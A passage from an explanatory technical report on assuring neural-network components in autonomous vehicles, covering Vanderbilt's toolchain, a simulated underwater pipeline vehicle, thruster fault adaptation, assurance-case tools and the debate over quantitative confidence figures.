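The path planner had three interchangeable versions. The first used the pipe's true position, which is available only in the simulator. The second was the neural network, which used only the camera images. The third followed fixed waypoints. The first version could not be used at sea, but it could supply the correct heading for every training image.

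To collect those images, the team ran the simulator 24 times. It used six pipe shapes, each with two straight sections joined by a bend, and their mirror images. The vehicle followed each of these 12 pipes twice, once as closely as possible and once with noise added to its path. Without the noisy runs, the network would have had no examples of how to get back to the pipe.

The team trained three existing network designs on a random 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%. Each network then steered the vehicle along a new pipe that bent 60 degrees to the left and, shortly after, 30 degrees to the right.

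| Network | Size | Mean squared error on test data | Heading error on the new pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 3.0 MB | 0.0018 | 0.44 degrees |
| Rausch-Net | 308.3 MB | 0.0020 | 0.59 degrees |
| CaffeNet | 535.1 MB | 0.0453 | 3.64 degrees |

The smallest network did best on both tests. Hartsell and colleagues suspected that 24 runs didn't provide enough data to train the larger ones.

The new pipe was a better test than the random split, which put near copies of the training images in the test set because consecutive camera images are almost identical. But it was only one pipe, on a flat and otherwise empty seabed. The heading error doesn't show how far the vehicle strayed, because that depends on whether the errors cancel out, as it did with TaxiNet. A constant error of 0.44 degrees would take the vehicle 77 centimetres off its line over 100 metres if nothing corrected it.

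### The monitor and the safety case

The toolchain can also train a monitor on the network's training data, using the conformal methods that Vanderbilt tested on its braking system. It includes NNV for formal verification, but this support was still at an early stage in 2019, and Hartsell and colleagues reported no proof about the camera network.

Engineers then build the assurance case in the same software. The case for the pipeline vehicle had about 100 blocks, and its main claim was that the vehicle never collides with the pipeline. The vehicle also had to keep the pipe in the camera's view and maintain a minimum speed. Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues show in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* how the most detailed claims link to test results, and to the components and datasets behind them. If a result contradicts a claim, the engineers return to an earlier stage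 and change the design, the data or the network.

### What the toolchain records

Whenever someone runs a simulation, trains a network or tests one, the toolchain saves a small file with all the settings and a reference to every input. A network's file lists its training data. If the training continued from an earlier network, the file also contains a copy of that network's file. A test's file identifies the network tested. Engineers can therefore trace a test result back to the original simulations.

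The data is too large for the model database, so it goes to a separate server. The database keeps the data's address and a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents with the SHA-1 algorithm. If even one pixel of a stored image changes, the fingerprint no longer matches. This is a good check against accidental changes but a weaker one against deliberate tampering, because researchers showed in 2017 how to make two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

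Vanderbilt's researchers argue that safety evidence needs such records because a network's quality depends on the quality and history of its training data. Engineers can read what changed between two versions of an ordinary program, but two versions of a network differ in millions of weights that mean nothing to a reader, so it is more useful to compare the datasets and settings that produced them.

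Suppose engineers discover that the simulated camera was tilted in three of the 24 runs. With the records, they can find every network trained on those runs, every test of those networks, and every claim in the safety case that relies on those tests. Without the records, they might have to repeat everything. The records can also show if someone has tested a network on its own training data, which would make its performance look better than it is.

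Keeping records by hand is slow and error-prone, so automating it is useful. But the records don't establish whether the data resembles conditions at sea. If every simulation has the same flat seabed, repeating the experiment will give the same result and still leave out rocks.

### Automating the design loop

Engineers usually go through these steps more than once, training a network, finding its weaknesses, collecting more data and training it again. In early versions of the toolchain, a developer had to wait for each step to finish, then pass its results to the next step and start it by hand. Computers often sat idle until someone noticed that a job was done.

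Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues therefore added workflow models in *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (2020). A workflow is a diagram in which boxes represent jobs, such as training or testing, and arrows show data passing from one job to the next. After a job, a short script can check the results and determine whether to repeat part of the workflow with new settings.

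For example, one workflow searched for the best way to train a network that labels each pixel of a sonar image as pipeline, seafloor or obstacle. It ran each of three training algorithms for 2, 4, 6 and 8 passes through the data. The table shows the network's error after each of the 12 runs.

| Passes through the data | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam | RMSprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.057 | 0.057 | 0.147 |
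| 4 | 0.996 | 0.032 | 2.485 |
| 6 | 0.951 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.904 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

RMSprop gave the lowest error after six passes, but a developer who tried each algorithm for only four would have rejected it. Setting up the workflow took less than an hour of the developer's time, although the computers took many hours to run it.

The largest workflow ran simulations, searched for good training settings, trained the monitor and tested the network in the complete vehicle. If the vehicle did badly in a test scenario, the workflow added that scenario to the training data and started again.

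This saves a lot of work, but Berkeley found with TaxiNet that extra training on difficult images can make a network worse overall, so each new version needs a full set of tests. A scenario also stops being an independent test once it has entered the training data, so engineers would have to keep some scenarios out of that data for the final evaluation.

The 2020 version also couldn't choose between branches or run the repetitions of a loop in parallel. If a job failed, a person had to fix the error, sometimes days later, and finding faults in the scripts required knowledge of the software's internals. In 2022, Karsai listed branching and parallel loops among the toolchain's features.

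Developers still maintained the assurance case by hand, and Hartsell and colleagues wanted to connect it to the workflows. Karsai's later talk on the project, *Tools for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, described traditional safety arguments as extensively documented but often informal, and very hard to apply to systems with learned components. Part of the problem was that software can't re-evaluate an argument that exists only as prose. The project therefore set out to formalise the arguments so that software could evaluate them again during operation.

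### Following a pipeline without a map

An inspection vehicle may have the approximate location of a pipeline's start but not its route. It has to find the pipe, follow its bends and continue across stretches buried in sand. GPS doesn't work underwater, so the vehicle also has to estimate its own position.

The BlueROV2 is normally a remotely operated vehicle on a cable. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) made a simulated version autonomous. Two of its six thrusters move it up and down, and the other four, set at 45 degrees, move and turn it horizontally.

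The vehicle finds the pipe with side-scan sonar, which sends out sound to both sides and builds an image line by line as the vehicle moves. A neural network labels the image, and other software estimates the pipe's position from the labels. A forward-looking sonar measures the distance to obstacles, and a second network filters out noise. The planning software uses this information to set a heading, speed and depth, which a conventional controller follows.

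A behaviour tree, a technique from computer games, selects the vehicle's actions by checking a list of conditions at regular intervals, for example once a second. The table lists the BlueROV2's emergency responses, with the highest priority first.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Low battery | Surface |
| Sensor failure | Surface |
| Obstacle closer than the mission allows | Surface, avoiding obstacles |
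| Battery only just sufficient for the return trip | Return to the starting point |
| Too far from the starting point | Return to the starting point |
| Pipe lost for more than 120 seconds | Circle until the sonar detects it again |

The vehicle waits 120 seconds before it starts to circle because the pipe may only be buried. But at 1 metre per second, it could travel 120 metres in the wrong direction in that time. If the pipe bends under the sand, it may then be out of the sonar's range.

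A monitor on the sonar network allows an earlier response. When the sonar images start to differ from the training data, the vehicle slows to its minimum speed. If the difference keeps growing, the vehicle stops updating its estimate of the pipe's position. Once the images resemble the training data again, it resumes the updates and returns to full speed. The vehicle also tries not to cross the pipe when it avoids an obstacle, because the sonar could then lose the pipe.

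These responses seem sensible, but there are no published figures on how well they work. Karsai and colleagues name distance from the ideal path and "pipe within camera field of view" as measures of performance, without giving results for either. Stojcsics and colleagues describe pipeline following in detail, but their experiments use missions with fixed waypoints.

### Losing a thruster

Those experiments tested how the vehicle responds to a damaged thruster. A small neural network compares the commands sent to the six thrusters with their actual speeds, taking into account the commanded change of heading. It then outputs one of 22 diagnoses. One is that all thrusters are healthy, and another is that a vertical thruster is faulty. The other 20 each identify a horizontal thruster and the approximate extent of its damage.

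If a horizontal thruster drops to 50 to 90% efficiency, perhaps because seaweed is blocking it, the software reduces the opposite thruster's thrust by the same amount so that the vehicle doesn't turn. Below 50%, it switches both off, which halves the horizontal thrust but lets the vehicle continue slowly. The software can't compensate for a damaged vertical thruster in this way, so it raises an alarm, and the vehicle surfaces if the warnings persist.

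A wrong diagnosis could make the software switch off two healthy thrusters. The team therefore added an evaluator that accepts or rejects each answer. The evaluator uses conformal p-values, which show how well the sensor readings fit each of the 22 answers compared with the calibration data. It calculates

score = 0.9 × credibility - 0.3 × confidence,

where credibility is the p-value of the network's answer, and confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value of any other answer. In the tests, the evaluator accepted answers that scored above -0.1.

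Because of the minus sign, the evaluator can accept the network's answer even when another fits much better. If the network's answer has a p-value of 0.05 and another answer has one of 0.7, confidence is 0.3 and the score is -0.045, so the evaluator accepts the network's answer. Stojcsics and colleagues chose these weights because they gave the best results on eight test sequences, a small number for setting such a rule.

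The team then tested the system on missions with sharp turns, where the network alone was right 84.05% of the time. The paper gives 98.37% for the network with the evaluator, but the two numbers don't seem to measure the same thing. The other published figures fit if 98.37% is the share of the network's correct answers that the evaluator accepted. In that case, out of every 100 answers, the evaluator accepted about 83 correct ones and 5 wrong ones and rejected the other 12 or 13. About 94.5% of the accepted answers were therefore correct, which is still a clear improvement on 84%.

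When the evaluator rejects an answer, the vehicle carries on as if all its thrusters were healthy. This avoids unnecessary changes but leaves a real fault uncorrected until the evaluator accepts a later answer. The software adapted to a fault after 2.4 seconds on average, but took 8.4 seconds for one mild fault in a rear thruster.

The final experiment had 60 missions, three for each of the 20 horizontal thruster faults. Each mission had five waypoints and a time limit of 150 seconds. The team ran the missions with and without the adaptation. The table includes averages calculated from the published results for each fault.

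| Result | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Missions not completed | 27 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Average cross-track error, all faults | 5.75 m | 1.99 m |
| Cross-track error, front thruster at 41% efficiency | 5.5 m | 1.4 m |
| Cross-track error, rear thruster at 41% efficiency | 12.4 m | 5.2 m |

Over all 20 faults, adaptation reduced the average error by about two thirds. In their text, Stojcsics and colleagues give an average of 1.63 metres with adaptation, but this leaves out the two faults for which no mission succeeded, while their average of 5.75 metres without adaptation includes the failures. The 1.63 metre figure therefore doesn't show that the damaged vehicle was more accurate than one with healthy thrusters, which had an average error of about 1.7 metres.

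All six failures with adaptation involved severe damage to a rear thruster. Switching off both rear thrusters brought the vehicle closer to its path, but it still didn't finish in time. None of the 60 missions included a thruster that had stopped completely.

### Checking the path ahead

The BlueROV2 software also includes the kind of short-term prediction that Vanderbilt used on its model racing car. According to ablecps' *Real-Time Reachability*, part of the toolchain's documentation, the vehicle makes an emergency stop if the predicted area touches an obstacle, then rises straight to the surface. Surfacing is a simple backup that aircraft and cars don't have, but it could be dangerous under a ship.

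Johnson (2024), in *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, shows this prediction during a simulated thruster failure, with one area for normal control and another for control with the damaged thruster. In a separate demonstration, the vehicle had to stay inside a permitted zone although its position, speed and heading were uncertain. But the stated uncertainty was only 0.025%, which is a quarter of a millimetre per second for a vehicle moving at 1 metre per second. A real vehicle without GPS is unlikely to measure its speed so precisely.

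The simulated sonar is also simpler than a real one. The simulator can add random noise to the distance readings, but noise that changes from one reading to the next is fairly easy to filter out. A rock that blocks the sound and hides part of the pipe would cause the same error in many consecutive readings. Stojcsics and colleagues left the transfer to a real BlueROV2 for future work.

### Northrop Grumman's vehicle

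A diagram by Karsai and colleagues shows that the Northrop Grumman vehicle had side-looking and forward-looking sonar, navigation sensors and two learned components. One was a perception network that processed the sonar images. The other was a network that received two values about the pipe, two about obstacles and two labelled "others", and chose a speed and heading. A conventional controller then steered the vehicle.

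This division let Vanderbilt analyse the control network without analysing any images. Vanderbilt combined that network with a model of the vehicle's motion, calculated where the vehicle could be after one step, and proved that it would not collide with the obstacle. The proof covers only that step, so the vehicle could still reach a position from which it can't avoid the obstacle later. It also assumes that the values from the perception network are correct. Johnson describes the robustness of that network as a separate challenge problem.

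DARPA reported on the vehicle in January 2020, after the program's first phase. Previously, operators would have needed to give it detailed, multi-step instructions, but the new software needed only basic mission guidance. DARPA wrote that the time and energy needed for the mission "were reduced significantly".

DARPA attributed the improvement to combining what would normally be several missions into one. In a conventional inspection, a vehicle might first survey a wide area and return to the surface. People would then look for the pipeline in the data and plan a closer inspection. A vehicle that recognises the pipeline on its own can start that inspection immediately. DARPA also mentioned that it can stay at the distance where its sonar gives the best images.

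The claim is therefore plausible, but DARPA gave no figures for the time or energy saved. If a survey takes three hours, the analysis two and the inspection three, a vehicle that does everything in one four-hour dive saves 50% of the total time but only 33% of the time underwater. Without the baseline, readers can't tell which kind of saving DARPA meant. The report also doesn't give the number of missions, the distance from the pipe or how often the vehicle lost it.

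It isn't entirely clear how much of the testing took place in the water. DARPA called the aircraft test a "live aircraft exercise" and the Army test a "physical system demonstration", but for the underwater vehicle it wrote only that the teams had integrated their technologies into a "demonstration platform".

Time and energy also measure efficiency rather than safety. A shorter mission leaves less time for something to go wrong, but a vehicle may save energy by taking a more direct, riskier route past obstacles. Judging its safety would require knowing how close it came to obstacles and what it did when its sonar network was wrong.

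Pennsylvania also worked on this vehicle. DARPA credited Vanderbilt with the toolchain but didn't say what Pennsylvania contributed. The Pennsylvania monitors that estimated whether an underwater vehicle would stay within sonar range of a pipeline are closely related to the task. Their results also came from simulation, so they don't supply the missing figures for the Northrop Grumman vehicle.

### Use of the tools since the program

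Other researchers can examine the BlueROV2 work more easily. The *ALC Toolchain* page on the Assured Autonomy portal offers the toolchain to registered users, with the simulated vehicle as a demonstration, and lists ReSonAte, Vanderbilt's method for recalculating risk during operation. According to ablecps' *UUV Activity definitions*, the developers had prepared the software to run on a real BlueROV2, but the release didn't yet include that part.

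It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the complete toolchain in 2026. Johnson linked to its latest public release in February 2024. The underwater simulation uses ROS Melodic, a version of a widely used robotics framework that lost official support in 2023, so new users may have to run old software or update the code themselves. NNV, which also works without the toolchain, is still being developed and took part in the 2026 verification competition.

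Most documented users were close to the project. Stojcsics and colleagues used the toolchain to develop the thruster network, and *Model based Design for Cyber Physical Systems with Learning Enabled Components* describes a student's work with Hartsell on collecting data for the pipeline vehicle. Other researchers have cited *CPS Design with Learning-Enabled Components*, including in a 2024 paper on underwater simulators, but a citation doesn't show that they used the software.

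## Assurance cases and the measurement of confidence

An assurance case for a taxiing aircraft may have to combine a proof, thousands of simulator runs and a monitor's records. *Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (2024) lists further kinds of evidence, including manufacturers' datasheets and calibration experiments. These measure different things, so engineers cannot simply add them up. Instead, they state which claim each piece of evidence supports. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues write in *Combining Software Evidence* that a structured argument lets developers work out what evidence they need and lets reviewers judge whether it is complete.

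### An argument for the taxiing aircraft

Vanderbilt and SGT drew their arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines the notation's main elements. A goal is a claim that needs support, and a strategy describes how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. A solution is evidence that directly supports a goal, such as a test result. An assumption is a condition that the argument takes as true.

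Here is an invented assurance case for an aircraft with a network like TaxiNet and a backup like the one Collins built. The top goal is that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway in no more than one taxi operation in a million. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses this target as an illustration. The strategy is to argue separately for a limit on how often the network would take the aircraft off the runway and a limit on how often the backup would then fail. If the limits are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, multiplying them gives one in a million.

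| Goal | Solution | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Without the backup, the aircraft would leave the runway in at most 1% of operations | Simulation: 0.5% of about 4,000 runs | Real conditions are no harder than the simulated ones |
| The backup keeps the aircraft on the runway if the true position is within the monitors' stated error | Proof about the software that selects a monitor and commands a stop | The brakes and steering behave as in the model |
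| When the network fails, the true position is outside the stated error at most once in 10,000 times | Tests of the GPS, vision and inertial monitors | The tests include the faults that occur in operation |

The proof gives little assurance if the monitors' stated error rates are wrong. Supporting the figure of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. The tests must also cover the situations in which the network fails, such as the intersection without markings. The vision monitor may fail there too, in which case a rate measured only on the rest of the runway would be too low.

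The assurance case would use a detector of unfamiliar images to check the assumption that the camera images resemble the simulated ones. If they stop resembling them, the 1% limit may no longer apply.

GSN has clear rules for drawing a diagram, but *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* describes the notation's semantics as "largely informal". The boxes and arrows don't show that the argument multiplies two rates, so engineers have to explain in words how the goals combine.

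### AdvoCATE, Resolute and the ALC editor

SGT worked with AdvoCATE, a tool developed at NASA's Ames Research Center that stores an argument together with the hazards, requirements and evidence it refers to. According to NASA's *AdvoCATE*, engineers can write arguments by hand or generate parts of them from patterns. For example, a pattern might require evidence for every measure against a hazard, and the tool could then create the matching goals for each listed hazard.

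AdvoCATE also draws bow-tie diagrams, which link threats, through a hazardous event, to consequences, and show the barriers on each path. Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. A faulty controller or invisible markings could take it too far from the centreline, and it might then run off the side. The barriers against the deviation are runtime monitoring, redundancy, and switching to a backup controller or perception system. Emergency braking is a barrier against the runway departure. Together, the barriers move the departure from the most frequent of five probability categories to the second rarest, but they don't change its severity. The GSN argument gives the reasons for believing that the barriers will work.

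Collins generated its argument from the system's design. In *Resolute*, Gacek, Backes and colleagues describe a language for writing assurance cases inside AADL architecture models, the kind of model Collins used for its taxiing backup. Engineers write claims as logical rules, which the Resolute tool applies to the components in the model. For example, a rule might count a monitor as independent only if it receives no data from the neural network. If an engineer later connects the GPS monitor to the network's output, Resolute can no longer support the claim that this monitor is independent.

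A rule can also accept a claim without checking anything. *Cyber Resilient Architectural Patterns* (Collins Aerospace, 2019) includes a sample rule which claims that a connection carries only well-formed data, and the condition for accepting the claim is "true". Resolute would accept the claim for any connection, so the argument would look complete even if nobody had replaced the placeholder with a real check.

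Cofer shows the Resolute argument for the taxiing aircraft. One branch relies on several different monitors, another on the proof that comes with the synthesised code, and a third on limiting unnecessary stops. Collins exported this argument to AdvoCATE for Boeing's challenge problem 1.1. Engineers could then connect an argument about the architecture to SGT's hazards and barriers, although Cofer doesn't show the combined case.

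*Developing and Maintaining the Assurance of Software with Open Source Components* (2024) describes an editor for Vanderbilt's ALC project that shows an assurance case as a tree, with a goal about the BlueROV underwater vehicle at the top. When an engineer edits the diagram, the software immediately updates the text files behind it. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) describes Vanderbilt's work on generating assurance cases automatically from design documents and evidence.

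The tools save clerical work, but they can't add a hazard that nobody has thought of. They also reflect the experience of people who write safety cases more than that of people who judge them. Denney acknowledged in NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) that the AdvoCATE developers had no experience as evaluators and needed "insight from decision makers". They did have experience of writing cases, and Denney and Pai report in *Tool support for assurance case development* (2022) that they used AdvoCATE in real projects with unmanned aircraft. In *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, Brat later listed Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration among the organisations where AdvoCATE had made an impact.

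### Confidence in one network's estimates

A GSN argument is written for people, and a moving aircraft can't act on it. Erfan Asaadi, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai therefore developed assurance measures, which express confidence that a component or system has a required property as a probability.

Their work from 2019, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, estimates how wrong a taxiing network is likely to be about the aircraft's cross-track error. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the error on a new image from known errors on similar images. In the simplest case there is only one known image, with an error of e metres. If the new image has a similarity k to it, between 0 and 1, the prediction is

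mean = ke, standard deviation = s√(1 - k²),

where s is the standard deviation of the error before any image is known. Suppose e is 1 metre and s is 2 metres. For a very similar image, with k at 0.9, the predicted error is 0.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.87. For an unfamiliar one, with k at 0.1, the predicted error is only 0.1 metres, but the standard deviation is 1.99. The probability that the error is below 2 metres falls from 90% to 68%. The small predicted error for the unfamiliar image is misleading on its own, so a decision has to use the whole distribution.

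The network in the experiment had learned from simulated images of a clear noon. The team ran it on 5,600 images from clear and overcast noons and fitted the Gaussian process to 600 of them. For other images from the same conditions, 68% of the network's errors fell within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted value, which matches a normal distribution. Only 91% fell within two, where a normal distribution would give 95%. Errors outside the wider range were therefore almost twice as common as expected, at 9% instead of 5%, and these errors matter most for safety.

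On one clear-noon drive, the uncertainty was very large for about the first 350 images, and some errors still fell outside the predicted range. The researchers suspected they had fitted the model to too few images of this kind. Uncertainty also rose noticeably in fog and at 6 pm, so the model might be useful for detecting unfamiliar conditions.

The Gaussian process works poorly with as many numbers as an image has pixels, so it compares features that the taxiing network extracts from each image. If the network extracts nearly the same features from two very different scenes, the Gaussian process treats the scenes as similar and may give high confidence to an estimate that is badly wrong.

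### Confidence in the whole taxiing system

An accurate network doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stays near the centreline. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* therefore models the camera, network, controller and aircraft together as a stochastic process, meaning one that develops over time partly by chance. It calculates

Pr(|CTE| < 2 m),

where CTE is the aircraft's true cross-track error. The industrial partner had asked professional pilots what the taxiing requirements should be.

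The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables that describe how a situation changes over time. It divides the width of the runway into nine intervals and assigns a probability to each. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven intervals within 2 metres of the centreline.

To follow the aircraft's movement, the model uses its probable position a third of a second earlier and the neural network's estimates of position and heading at that time, since these determined the steering. If p(j) is the probability that the aircraft was in interval j, the probability that it is now in interval i is

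p(i) = sum over j of p(i | j, estimates) × p(j).

The model also uses the current camera image, from which 280 decision trees, trained on images with known positions, estimate how likely each interval is. It includes a detector of unusual images because position estimates from such images are unreliable.

The team fitted the model to about 37,000 simulated images. The model can also forecast the next two seconds, in six steps, without new images. The researchers chose two seconds based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit.

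In one test scenario, the model gave about 95% confidence that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the centreline. This figure applies to a single moment and is not a success rate for taxiing. To test the model more broadly, the researchers compared its outputs, and those of the neural network alone, with the aircraft's true position in the simulator.

| Network's training images | Test conditions | Violations detected: network, model | Safe positions recognised: network, model |
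|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | Clear, 7:30 am | 95%, 100% | 85%, 100% |
| Afternoon | Clear, 10:15 am | 87%, 100% | 83%, 100% |
| Afternoon | Overcast, 7:30 am | 85%, 100% | 87%, 100% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1%, 99% | 100%, 80% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 am | 20%, 80% | 100%, 98% |

The overcast test at 12:15 pm is the best argument for such a model. The neural network's own estimates revealed only 1% of the violations, while the model detected 99%. But the model also wrongly rejected 20% of the safe positions, which could cause unnecessary stops. In the clear test at 11:45 am, it missed a fifth of the violations. The paper doesn't give the number of violations in each test, so the perfect scores are hard to interpret. If a test had only 30 violations, a model that detected them all could still miss up to 10% in the long run.

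### From a probability to a command

The team considered the claim of safe taxiing to no longer hold once the probability of being 2 metres or more from the centreline reached 30%. The industrial partner chose this threshold using engineering judgment, to avoid both runway departures and frequent stops. The software combined the measure with a simple estimate of how likely the aircraft was to run off the runway, then commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. For example, the aircraft might continue at a 5% probability of a violation, but at 40% it might slow down in the middle of a wide runway or stop near the edge. A display also showed the measure to the safety observers.

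The rule has a problem with inputs unlike the fitting data. According to the paper, these produce a uniform distribution over the aircraft's possible positions. If that means an equal probability for each of the nine intervals, the two outside the limit have a combined probability of 2/9, or about 22%, which is below the 30% threshold. The claim of safe taxiing would then still hold, even though the model's output gave no information about the aircraft's position. Engineers could fix this by requiring the aircraft to slow down whenever the detector of unusual images raises an alarm, whatever the probability.

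### The dispute over confidence figures

The best-known criticism of such figures is Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), from another NASA centre. It examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. One was an earlier method by Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli, in which analysts rate each source of uncertainty from "very low" to "very high" and software computes weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the methods. They could not test the other three fairly because they had no suitable worked examples.

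In one test, they took an argument covering 21 hazards and replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that the system was unsafe. The calculated support for the top claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what was known about it, and the support fell to 0.079. The calculated support depended far more on how analysts had divided the hazards than on whether one of them was controlled.

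Graydon and Holloway also objected that many of the inputs have no trustworthy data behind them, so analysts must rely on expert judgment. Few of the proposals explained how high a confidence figure must be before someone approves a system.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai avoided some of these problems by modelling the aircraft instead of the argument, fitting the model to recorded data, comparing it with true positions and stating a threshold. They criticised earlier methods, including Denney and Pai's own, for relying on subjective data. But people still chose the intervals, the links between variables and the threshold, and the data came from a simulator. The 22% result also shows that a precise probability can hide a lack of evidence.

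*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the most detailed defence. Reviewers first check that every step of the argument is logically sound, then look for reasons to doubt it, and calculate confidence only if the argument passes both checks. They would therefore reject an argument with strong evidence of an uncontrolled hazard before calculating confidence in it. This answers the counterexample, but it relies on the reviewers to find such problems. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their formulas, like most, are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many.

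They have also dropped their earlier formulas for general use. One multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims, so ten claims at 95% gave 60%. A more cautious one added up the doubts and gave 50%. Both always gave very low confidence for large arguments. In the new method, the formula depends on how the claims are related. If each claim covers a different part of the problem, their confidence levels are averaged. If several address the same concern in different ways, the combined confidence can be higher.

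The calculation still multiplies the result by the confidence in each condition a step needs to be valid, such as a complete list of hazards. With 90% confidence that the known hazards are under control and 85% that the list is complete, the total is 76.5%. Graydon and Holloway had found that in one method, lowering confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced the total only from 90% to 86%.

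Confidence figures can also show where more work would help. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

R = P × R1 + (1 - P) × R2,

where P is the probability that the safety argument is correct, R1 the risk if it is, and R2 the risk if it isn't. Suppose the taxiing argument supports a risk of one in a million, there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk would then be one in a thousand. The total is about one in 20,000, some 50 times the target. A better proof of the same claim would hardly change this, whereas checking the argument's doubtful assumptions could. The example also shows the critics' point, since both the 5% and the one in a thousand are guesses.

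Most practitioners seem unconvinced by quantitative methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom had a positive opinion of these methods. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

Confidence figures are easiest to defend when someone can compare them with what happened, as with the position of a taxiing aircraft. There will seldom be enough data to do this for a top-level claim of one accident in a million operations.

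### Writing down the doubts

Critics and defenders of the numbers can both use defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. For the taxiing aircraft, one defeater might be that a dirty lens could cause errors in both the network and the vision monitor. Engineers could add another camera, show that GPS is accurate enough without the vision monitor, or accept the remaining risk and explain why. A reader could not tell from an average which of these they had done.

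*Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier paper by Bloomfield and Rushby, links confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that developers have considered. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record of each defeater's rationale and severity, and warns that people can manipulate confidence figures. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that a qualitative defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged, so it can't represent a slight loss of confidence.

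*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example of putting defeaters first. It examines a different kind of safety case, Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model lacks the ability to scheme against its developers. The reviewers did not assess confidence in the argument because it still had unresolved defeaters. They recommend that reviewers decide which parts of a case are weakest before reading the developer's own assessment.

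Even a careful reviewer can list only the doubts that come to mind. Berkeley needed simulations to find TaxiNet's weakness at the runway intersection, and someone reading only the argument might never have thought of it.

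## Assurance cases recomputed in operation and after further learning

An assurance case that is correct when it is approved can become wrong later if rain starts during a run, a runway turns out to have gaps in its markings, or engineers retrain the network. Researchers call the response to any of these changes "dynamic", but the work involved is very different for each.

| What changes | What engineers need | What the program demonstrated |
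|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | A risk model prepared in advance, and monitors that supply its inputs | Running estimates on Boeing's taxiing system and on two simulated vehicles |
| An assumption in the argument | Links from operating data to claims, and people who can revise the case | A framework; the detailed examples came later |
| The network's weights | New evidence about the new weights | Safe training on simulated control problems |

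### From a bow-tie diagram to an accident rate

Vanderbilt's ReSonAte recalculates risk as conditions change. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) explain it with a self-driving car. Engineers first analyse a hazard, here an obstruction on the road, and draw a bow-tie diagram for it. The left side shows two threats, a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path. The middle shows the event to prevent, approaching the obstruction too fast, and the right side shows the consequence, a collision. The driving network is the barrier on the left, because it should slow the car in time. Radar-based automatic emergency braking is the barrier on the right, for when the network doesn't slow the car.

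A barrier works better in some conditions than in others, so the team measured the success rates in simulation. It used 300 scenes to find out how well the network slows down for other vehicles. Each scene contained only that threat, while the weather and camera faults varied. For a yes-or-no condition such as a blurred camera, the estimated success rate is

1 - (k + 1)/(n + 2),

where n is the number of scenes with a blurred camera and k is the number of those in which the car still approached too fast. If that happened in 19 of 98 scenes, the success rate would be 0.8. The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of good scenes from producing a rate of 100%. The detector of unfamiliar images gives a number instead of a yes or no, so the team fitted a curve to its output.

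The car had six yes-or-no fault detectors, so 300 scenes would have given an average of fewer than five for each of the 64 possible combinations. ReSonAte therefore estimates the effect of each condition separately and combines the results. For two conditions, it multiplies the two success rates and divides by the overall success rate. If the network succeeds 90% of the time overall, 60% with a blurred camera and 75% with a partly blocked one, the estimate for both faults together is 0.6 × 0.75 / 0.9, or 50%. This assumes that the conditions are independent. When they aren't, the formula can give impossible results, such as 113% for two conditions with success rates of 95% each when the overall rate is 80%.

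While the vehicle is operating, the software looks up the failure rates for the current conditions and calculates

accident rate = threat rate × failure rate of barrier 1 × failure rate of barrier 2.

If several threats can lead to the same event, it adds up their contributions.

Suppose an underwater vehicle has a 10% chance of meeting a rock during a mission. A network that uses camera images to steer around rocks fails 5% of the time, and an emergency stop triggered by sonar fails 20% of the time. The probability of an accident is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001. If murky water raises the network's failure rate to 50%, the probability rises tenfold to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, even though nothing on the vehicle has broken.

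As with Pennsylvania's monitors, multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently. If the rocks that the camera network misses are all too small for the sonar as well, the emergency stop does not help in those cases. The probability in clear water is then 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, five times the calculated figure.

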